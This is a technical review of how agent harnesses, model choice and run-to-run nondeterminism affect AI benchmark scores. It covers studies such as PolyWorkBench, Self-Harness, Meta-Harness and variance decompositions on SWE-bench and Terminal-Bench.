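Evidence is mixed on whether a model performs best in its maker's own harness, as would be expected if it was trained there. In PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 points higher in Claude Code than in any other harness, but Opus 4.7 did equally well in Hermes, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better in two other harnesses than in OpenAI's Codex. Lee and colleagues report that on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Claude Code (58.0%) and reached 62.9% to 81.8% in eight other hand-built harnesses. Some teams had tuned their harnesses for that benchmark, which would outweigh any advantage the model had in Claude Code.

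*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the home harness with a neutral one more directly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did a programming job once in their maker's own harness and once in Cursor, a third company's coding product. Across eight matched pairs, the maker's harness improved the result by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave the better result in five, which is no better than chance. With Claude Opus 4.7, the effect seemed to depend on how much the model reasoned. Claude Code was worse than Cursor at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.03 to 0.05 better at the three higher ones.

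#### Habits in following instructions

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested how models respond to three prompts with different amounts of instruction. Cho calls these harnesses, but only the prompt changes. The light prompt contains a role and the task. The balanced prompt adds a four-step procedure and a list of files the model may change. The strict prompt has six stages, criteria for success and rules for checking the work. Each model attempted 24 small tasks once with each prompt.

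| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma4, 2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

One task is worth 4.2 points, so many of these differences are only one or two tasks. Gemini's drop is larger, from 23 successes to 14 and 16 with the two longer prompts. All 18 of its failures with those prompts were answers in the wrong format, while it still succeeded at every task that asked it to edit or repair a file. Cho suggests that a long list of stages leads the model to describe its work instead of returning only the required data.

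If so, the fault is easy to fix in code. Many of these attempts might have succeeded with a harness that extracts the data from a longer answer, or rejects a malformed answer and asks again. A harness without such code suits only models that follow the format on their own.

#### How much instruction a model can use

The smallest Qwen model solved no tasks with the light prompt, 14 with the balanced prompt and only one with the strict prompt. It apparently needed some guidance but did badly with a lot. Model size doesn't predict this sensitivity well, because Gemma4 has about as many parameters and did equally well with all three prompts. Both models had the same 4,096-token limit, so the Qwen model probably didn't fail simply because the prompt was too long for its context window.

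Self-Harness's changes to its Terminal-Bench harnesses also differed from model to model. MiniMax M2.5 needed reminders to produce the required file early, Qwen3.5 needed rules against repeating failed commands, and GLM-5 needed help with its shell sessions. A harness with all of these rules would be longer and would give each model instructions about mistakes it doesn't make.

### A model trained for many harnesses

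DeepSeek tried to make its model's performance independent of the harness. During reinforcement learning, it trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several versions of Claude Code, in the open-source harnesses OpenCode and Pi, and in different modes of its own harness. It then merged copies of the model that had trained in different harnesses and continued training the merged model. The table shows how the finished model performed in each harness with the same settings and tasks.

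| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, programmed tool calls | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The model works in every harness, and none of its scores collapses as Claude Opus 4.8's did in Codex on PolyWorkBench. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities don't depend on any one harness. But the remaining spreads of 8.7 and 6.5 points are not small, and they are unlikely to be noise, since DeepSeek ran each task eight times on DeepSWE and three times on Terminal-Bench, and scores across four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points. In mini-SWE-agent, which DeepSeek used for its headline result, the model narrowly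 beats Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) on DeepSWE. With its OpenCode score, it would rank behind two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 (67.5%) and GLM-5.3 (66.9%).

Although its training included OpenCode, the model got its lowest DeepSWE score in that harness. The two harnesses with the highest scores have only a shell, which fits the earlier result that this model does better with one tool than with 26.

It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the varied training. Measuring this would require training a second copy of the model for just as long in a single harness. GLM-5.1 was even less sensitive to the harness on PolyWorkBench, and nobody has established why.

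### Do harness effects fade as models improve?

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the gap in scores between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified shrank with each generation of Claude models, although they did not compare the same two harnesses each time. If the trend were general, evaluators could soon stop accounting for the harness.

In PolyWorkBench, by contrast, the newer model is more sensitive to the harness in both pairs of successive models. The spread across harnesses rose from 0.188 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.225 for Opus 4.8, and from 0.009 for GLM-5.1 to 0.064 for GLM-5.2. The newer models improved a lot in their best harness and much less in some others. Opus 4.8 scored almost 13 points higher than Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but only half a point higher in Hermes.

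The Terminal-Bench 2 scores that Lee and colleagues collected show something similar for Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which were both run with the same three hand-built harnesses. From the worst harness to the best, Opus gained 16.7 points (58.0% to 74.7%) and Haiku gained 6.2 (27.5% to 33.7%), though the gains are fairly similar in proportion to their scores. In Cho's results, sensitivity to the harness doesn't steadily rise or fall with capability, since the two most sensitive models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model with 2 billion parameters. Cho's results cover only one model per level of capability and one attempt per task, so they can refute a strict rule but can't establish a new one.

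These findings are compatible if some harness effects shrink as models improve and others don't. Help with routine work does seem to matter less for stronger models. In the trade-data test, the four strongest models did as well without it as with it, while the weaker ones failed without it. But a time limit, a missing tool or an unfamiliar format for tool calls can hold back a strong model as much as a weak one, and the strong model's score can fall further because it starts higher. Benchmarks where models already score near the maximum can hide this.

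### Harnesses that models design

Developers have started to let models write and improve harnesses. If researchers measure the improvement on tasks that the model writing the harness hasn't seen, the results give some idea of how much of a low score was due to the harness.

#### A model improving its own harness

Self-Harness starts with a very simple harness with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The model runs on one set of tasks, groups its failures by cause and proposes several small changes to the harness. The program keeps a change only if it raises the number of successes on these tasks or on a second, held-out set, without lowering it on either. The table gives success rates on the held-out tasks. The last column is the share of the original failures that the new harness removed, which is (new − old) / (100 − old).

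| Benchmark | Model | Plain harness | Improved harness | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 36% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 34.8% | 40.9% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.2% | 39.4% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 3% |
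| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 45.6% | 55.0% | 17% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 44.4% | 31% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 41.1% | 77.8% | 62% |

Changing the harness but not the model eliminated most of GLM-5's failures on AppWorld, where an agent works with simulated apps. The useful changes made agents retrieve all the relevant data from the apps and report completion correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model succeeded in just one more of its 66 attempts with a changed harness.

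The held-out tasks helped decide which changes to keep, so changes that did well on them by luck were more likely to survive, and the held-out scores may overstate the improvement. This risk is greatest on Terminal-Bench, which has 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each, and smaller on AppWorld, which has 90. Luck alone can't plausibly explain GLM-5's rise on AppWorld from 74 to 140 successful attempts out of 180.

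#### Searching for a better harness

Meta-Harness uses a strong coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to write harnesses for other models. After each round, the agent can read the code, scores and full trajectories of all earlier candidates. In the text-sorting test, access to the trajectories raised the median candidate's accuracy to 50.0%, from 34.6% when the agent saw only code and scores.

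Lee and colleagues tested the best text-classification harness on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-designed ACE and 67.0% for the model with no examples. They also searched for a harness that retrieves useful solved problems for a model working on olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, the resulting harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. The gain was only 1.3 points over an ordinary keyword search of the same solved problems.

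On Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the harnesses it started from. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so this small gain may not carry over to other tasks. Automated design seems to help most when the starting harness is poor. A large improvement over a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence of how far a carefully built harness is from the best possible one.

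#### Strong models helping weaker ones

Qian and colleagues asked strong models to build harnesses that would help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder could use 195 questions with answers to develop its harness, which the researchers then tested on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% correctly without a harness. Its average across 57 harnesses was 76.3%, and it reached 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 answered 61.9% correctly without a harness. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% with harnesses it had written itself.

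Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already stronger, gained less, rising from 76.1% to 87.1%. Extra structure can interfere with a model that already does well without it, and Flash's scores fell on two of the four question sets, from 82% to 77% and from 98% to 96%.

Some of the improvement comes from code that answers questions without the model. Just over half of the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini contained a program that solved some questions by fixed rules. In one question set, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, and the best builders turned this pattern into rules that raised the score from half correct without a harness to 100%. That gain mainly reflects the builder's ability to find the pattern. The other gains are better evidence that the plain prompt had limited the model's score. For example, all 57 harnesses included code to extract the chosen answer reliably,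 so a badly formatted reply no longer counted as wrong.

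## Dividing the credit between model and harness

Changing only the harness has moved scores by less than one percentage point in some cases and more than twenty in others, and changing only the model has moved them by more than fifty. These figures don't show whether the model or the harness matters more, because each depends on which models or harnesses the researchers swapped. A factorial evaluation, which runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, makes the comparison fairer because researchers can separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's.

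### The parts of a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out this split for agents that do medical work, but it applies to any benchmark. If model m runs in harness h, its score on run r is

yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The main effect of the model, αₘ, is how far its average across all harnesses lies above or below μ. The main effect of the harness, βₕ, is how far its average across all models lies above or below μ. The interaction, γₘₕ, is the pair's average score minus the sum of the first three terms, so it is positive when a model and a harness work unusually well together. The last term, εₘₕᵣ, is how far a single run's score lies above or below the pair's average.

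Researchers compare the sizes of these parts by squaring each effect and averaging the squares, which gives a variance for each part. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four variances add up exactly to the variance of all the scores.

One run per pair is not enough to separate the interaction from run-to-run variation. A locked-harness evaluation, which tests all models in one harness, measures αₘ and γₘₕ together, so its ranking of the models may not hold in another harness.

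### The harness as a controller

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues use an idea from control engineering to argue that the harness often matters more than the model. A controller observes the result of each action and uses it to adjust the next one, as a thermostat does. They argue that in an agent, the harness is the controller and the model only proposes actions.

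Zhang and colleagues name three properties of the harness that affect long tasks. Stability is whether an attempt, on average, keeps moving closer to its goal or at least no further away. Context drift is how quickly relevant information disappears from what the model sees. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a useful correction. A better model may make fewer errors, but they argue that the response to an error depends on the harness and doesn't improve when the model does.

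They limit the claim to long tasks and to frontier models of similar strength. They formally state that the variance due to the harness is often "comparable to or larger than" the variance due to the model, but later write that the harness and the interaction together dominate. They say that a factorial experiment on long tasks with comparable models would refute the claim if it showed that the model variance is larger.

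The argument shows how a harness can affect the result, but not by how much. The claim that a better model doesn't improve the response to errors is also too strong, because the model reads the error message and decides what to do next. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, thinking models stayed accurate after earlier mistakes, and the strongest models in the trade-data test retried failed requests without help from the harness. Zhang and colleagues did not measure stability, drift or lag in their experiment, so their claim depends on the scores.

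### Three models in three harnesses

The experiment used GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps. Each model ran twice in each of three harnesses:

- *Minimal* gives the model the whole history and raw error messages, and doesn't retry failed tool calls.
- *Improved* summarizes older steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary failures.
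- *Full* adds a self-check after each step, detection of repeated actions, checks on the output and the ability to return to an earlier point.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 12.17 |
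| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 13.72 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 18.48 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | 2.37 | – |

GLM-5.1, for example, averages 58.17, and its three scores differ from that by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33. The squares of these differences are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, and their average, the variance, is 29.56. The same calculation gives 12.17 and 13.72 for the other two models, so the variance across harnesses averages 18.48 over the three models.

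The variance across models is calculated down the columns instead. In the Minimal harness, the models' scores differ from their average of 53.17 by −0.67, +1.83 and −1.17, which gives a variance of 1.72. The average variance for the three harnesses is 2.37, and dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues report.

Variances are in squared points, which makes the contrast look larger. Taking square roots gives a typical spread of 4.3 points across harnesses and 1.5 across models, a ratio of 2.8.

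#### Separating the main effects

The harness averages in the table differ from the overall average of 58.11 by −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06 points, so the harness main effect has a variance of 16.67. The model averages differ from it by only +0.06, +0.89 and −0.94 points, so the model main effect has a variance of 0.56.

The remaining variance comes from interaction between model and harness, plus the run-to-run variation left after averaging two runs. For GLM-5.1 in the Full harness, the main effects predict a score of 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, a difference of 2.3 points. Squaring these differences and averaging them over all nine pairs gives 1.81. The harness main effect accounts for 88% of the variance in the table, the model main effect for 3% and the remainder for 9%.

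The two averages in the ratio of 7.8 both include this remainder:

18.48 = 16.67 + 1.81

2.37 = 0.56 + 1.81

Changing only the harness or only the model moves the score by that component's main effect and by the interaction between the two. Wang and colleagues prove that the average variance across harnesses is larger than the average variance across models exactly when the harness main effect has the larger variance. The interaction can't change which variance is larger, but it pulls their ratio toward 1. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the model and harness have similar main effects, or that the interaction is much larger than both.

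Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 includes the interaction, which is easy to miss because they use the same labels for the main effects and for the averages that include the interaction. Without it, the ratio would be about 30, but the model effect is so close to zero that the exact ratio is almost meaningless.

#### How the choice of models and harnesses affects the ratio

Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They designed the harnesses to differ. Given these choices, one would expect a small model effect and a large harness effect.

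Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of these three in every harness, a modest gap for SWE-bench Verified, would leave the harness main effect at 16.67 but raise the model main effect from 0.56 to about 75. The ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.23, even though switching harnesses would change each original model's score by exactly as much as before.

The ratio also depends on which harnesses are included. Without the Minimal harness, which few developers would use in a product, the ratio for the original three models is 3.3.

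The claim is about models of similar strength, so it is reasonable to select them. But this restriction makes the claim hard to refute, because models that differ a lot don't count as comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability and no measure of how different two harnesses are, and they don't present 7.8 as a general figure.

#### Whether the rankings really changed

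The models rank differently in each harness. GPT-5.4 is first in Minimal, Kimi K2.6 in Improved and GLM-5.1 in Full. Comparing three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses gives nine chances for two models to swap places. Zhang and colleagues count six swaps, which they treat as evidence of interaction between model and harness.

Six reversals is the maximum, because two models can swap places in at most two of the three harness comparisons. It is also unsurprising for models this close together, since all six would occur 47% of the time if chance alone decided the models' order in each harness. The first of the two runs alone has only three reversals, because two of the comparisons are ties.

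The two runs of each pair never differ by more than one point, so run-to-run variation appears to be small here. The runs agree more closely than one would expect if even ten of the 100 tasks could pass or fail from one run to the next. But this agreement does not show how the models would compare on a different set of tasks. In the SWE-bench data that Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed, agents with different models in the same harness agreed on at most 88% of tasks. If two equally good agents disagree on 12 tasks out of 100, their scores will typically differ by about 3.5 points by chance. Eight of the nine gaps between models in the grid are smaller than that, and the largest is 5 points.

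The harness effect is much harder to explain by chance. Every model improved from Minimal to Improved and again from Improved to Full, for a total gain of 8.5 to 13 points. The experiment is good evidence that a careful harness beats a crude one on these tasks, but weak evidence about how the models rank or which harness suits which model.

### Evidence from a wider range of models

Studies that include both strong and weak models tend to find that the model matters more than the harness. The largest, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran in Terminus-2 and in its own developer's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

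Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for about three quarters of the variance in scores. Shi and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed model, a statistical method, to give each benchmark its own baseline and estimate how much each language model and each harness added to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst language models differed by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, so the gap between models was 5.2 times as large.

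This ratio compares ranges, so it isn't on the same scale as the 7.8 of Zhang and colleagues. If the model and harness effects have similarly shaped distributions, a ratio of 5.2 between ranges corresponds to about 27 between variances. The range also tends to grow with the number of models or harnesses compared. If the underlying spreads were equal, the range across eight models would be about 1.4 times the range across four harnesses, which is far too little to explain the result.

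A more serious weakness of the design is that no GPT model ran in Claude Code and no Claude model ran in Codex. The two harnesses can be compared only through Terminus-2, so the results don't show whether Codex is a good harness in general or only suits GPT models. Averaging over 54 benchmarks can also hide harness effects that are positive on some and negative on others. Many of the benchmarks, such as SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, consist of questions with short answers, where Zhang and colleagues wouldn't expect the harness to matter much.

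The same paper includes a test of nine models on 82 hard tasks, again with two harnesses per model. Across all nine, average success rates ranged from 2.4% to 23.8%, while the developer's harness (or Claude Code, for the six models without one in the test) beat Terminus-2 by an average of only 1.2 points. The picture changes if one looks only at the two best models:

| Model | Codex or Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
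|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Here models differ by about 5.5 points on average, and harnesses by about 6.7. The same dataset can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on how many models one includes. The figures for the top two are rough, because each agent attempted each task only once and GPT-5.5's drop of 8.5 points amounts to seven tasks. Shi and colleagues note that Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, which explains part of the gap.

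Harness effects were smaller still in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information into a hierarchy. Average scores for its nine models spanned 27.2 points, while the main effects of the harnesses ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to the choice of harness, with 5.3 points between its best and worst.

#### A full grid of medical agents

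Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times per pair, so they could estimate all four parts of the score. Their 107 tasks fall into four groups: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, work with clinical data files, and administrative jobs in a web browser. The last two columns show the variance across harnesses divided by the variance across models, for all five models and for the paper's three main models.

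| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run | Ratio, five models | Ratio, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Data files | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% | – | – |

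Across all five models, the choice of model has a larger main effect than the choice of harness in every group. Leaving out two of the models reverses this result for patient histories, even though the harnesses and tasks are the same.

Wang and colleagues add the interaction's share of the variance to the harness's share and get roughly a quarter. The sum is correct, but the interaction belongs as much to the model as to the harness. Adding it to the model's share instead gives 69% of the variance.

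Much of the harness effect on calculations and patient histories came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. In nine of the ten pairings of a model with one of these task groups, the share of attempts that produced an answer varied more between harnesses than did the scores on questions the model answered in every harness. For example, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at calculation tasks. So a harness can change the score a lot without making the model's answers much better or worse.

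This study shows that the result of Zhang and colleagues can't be extended to agents in general. It doesn't refute their claim, because the models it tested are small by current standards and some are much better than others at these tasks.

### The same agents on different tasks

The division of credit between model and harness can change with the tasks, even if the models and harnesses stay the same. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) in four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi and Codex CLI), with four attempts at each task. The table applies the decomposition to the average scores from that study on four benchmarks. The interaction column includes the run-to-run variation that remains after averaging.

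| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction | Variance across harnesses / across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (conversations with customers) | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench-45 (45 software repairs) | 34% | 34% | 32% | 0.99 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with a long context) | 9% | 67% | 23% | 2.77 |

The harness hardly matters on average on VitaBench, but on LOCA-Bench it matters far more than the model, mainly because every model did much better in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3, for example, scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and between 12.7% and 24.0% in the other three harnesses. Running only one of these benchmarks could therefore give a misleading picture of how much the harness matters in general.

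On SWE-bench-45, the credit splits almost evenly between the model, the harness and their interaction, so the ratio of 0.99 does not show how large the interaction is. MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better in Codex CLI (36.1%) than in OpenCode (32.2%), so the ranking of the two models reverses. With only 45 tasks, the exact shares are uncertain, but MiniMax's 32-point gap between harnesses is too large to dismiss.

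Averaging over benchmarks can hide an interaction between model and harness. *When Agents Fail* also measures how often an attempt ends normally with a result that the benchmark can score, correct or not. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, this rate was 17.6 points lower on SWE-bench-45 than the main effects predict, and 14.4 points higher on LOCA-Bench. Over all six benchmarks in the study, the interaction for this pair averages only 0.1 points.

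### Single swaps and best choices

Some evidence comes from comparing individual changes instead of dividing up the variance. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks, gave 11 agents five attempts at each task. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to the DSH harness raised its score by 11.0 points. The paper contrasts this with changing the model while keeping the harness fixed.

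| Change | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HY4: DSH instead of CodeBuddy | 11.0 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| In DSH: HY4 instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.0 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| In Codex: GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Sol | 5.2 | 0.0 to 10.5 |
| In CodeBuddy: HY4 instead of HY4 Flash | 5.1 | 0.7 to 9.7 |

*DeltaScience* concludes that changing the harness matters more than changing the model. But the comparison includes only one harness swap, and its interval overlaps with all the others. The model swaps are also small changes, two of them between versions from the same family. About two of the 11 points come from tasks that require specialized chemistry tools, where agents using CodeBuddy scored zero. Scores across all 11 agents range from 19.8 to 61.3, but most of the agents differ in both model and harness, so it is impossible to tell how much of that range is due to each.

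The paper's own decomposition treats each agent as a whole, so it can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. It attributes 52.3% of the variance to task difficulty, 15.9% to the agent and 31.8% to everything else, including how well particular agents suit particular tasks. The 15.9% isn't directly comparable with the larger shares in the medical study, because Wang and colleagues averaged over the tasks first, which removes differences in difficulty from the total.

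Credit can also be divided by comparing the gains from choosing the best model and the best harness. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, finds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from the benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. These gains depend on the extremes, so adding one very poor harness or model can change the comparison. In their own analysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Guo and colleagues find gaps between harnesses well beyond the standard errors, but conclude that agents still need a strong model.

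### What "which matters more" can mean

How much of an agent's performance is due to the model and how much to the harness depends on which models and harnesses are compared, on which tasks, and with which statistics. Studies reach different conclusions largely because they differ in these choices. Any claim that one matters more should specify all of them.

The question can still be answered for a particular decision. Someone choosing between a small, cheap model and a frontier model should usually expect the model to matter more, as long as both harnesses work properly. Someone choosing among the leading models, which are often only a few points apart, may gain more by changing the harness. Zhang and colleagues have this second situation in mind, and the evidence for their claim is strongest when one harness is crude or lacks a tool the tasks require. VitaBench and LOCA-Bench show that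 switching between two mature harnesses can have anything from a negligible to a very large effect.

If every model on a leaderboard ran in the same harness, the main effect of that harness raises or lowers all the scores equally. A harness that added ten points to every model would produce a large harness variance but leave the ranking unchanged. Whether the ranking would hold in another harness depends on how large the interaction between model and harness is compared with the differences between the models. If the leaderboard mixes harnesses, the main effect also distorts the ranking. A high ratio like 7.8 is therefore a warning about leaderboards that mix harnesses, but not by itself about those that use only one.

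Developers deciding what to work on need to know how much a better harness or a better model would add, and at what cost. The variance in scores among existing harnesses is a poor guide to this, because if they all had the same flaw, the variance could be close to zero even though fixing the flaw could raise every score.

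## Variation between repeated runs of the same agent

In the grid of medical agents, variation between runs of the same agent accounted for 8% to 40% of the variance in scores. Most agent papers report a single run, so their readers can't tell how much the score would change in another run.

### Why an unchanged agent varies

The most familiar cause of this variation is sampling, the random draw of each token from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the output should be the same every time.

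Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's probabilities come from a huge number of such sums, so if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is more probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% in one run, while "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in another.

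One proposed cause of variation between runs is the order in which a chip's parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this explanation, because the usual computations give identical results when repeated on identical input. It argues that the main cause is that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up the sums.

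One lab asked a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

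Few testers can use this remedy with commercial models, because they don't control the server. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some current frontier models may not even accept a temperature setting.

Rounding can noticeably change scores. Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points on AIME'24, which has only 30 mathematics problems, and 1.0 point on a set of 500 problems. Computing with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

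An agent's results also depend on things outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists tools that fail, databases that change and providers that update a model without changing its name. In τ-bench, the simulated customer may phrase its messages differently in each run. *ContractBench* (2026) removes most of these causes with a simulated clock and fixed random seeds. Eight of its 33 tasks account for most of the remaining variation, mainly because they require the agent to act before something expires or stay within a limit on requests.

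### How one word changes the outcome

When two runs of an agent produce different tokens, each token becomes part of the context for everything that follows in its run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example in which the agent had to make the Paginator class in the web framework Django, which splits lists into pages, easier to loop over. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

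In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and in the second it searched the whole directory. It found the right file both times. But in the first run it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, while in the second it read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

Runs usually diverge early. For one of the agents, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the trajectory. Most early differences are probably harmless, since two phrasings of the same plan can lead to the same command. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to vary more on longer tasks because differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying task length.

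### Ten runs of each agent

Their main experiment measures how much all this affects the score. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own nano-agent, at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of these 12 settings ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the average success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

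| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. A team that ran its agent only once could have reported any score between the worst and the best.

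Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and the standard deviation was higher in four of them. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance, but a large reduction would have been visible.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. A tester who chooses it for reproducibility may therefore get scores that don't reflect the agent as people use it. *GYROval* (2026) cites a related warning from the statistician Evan Miller that lowering the temperature can bias the estimate or turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't average out.

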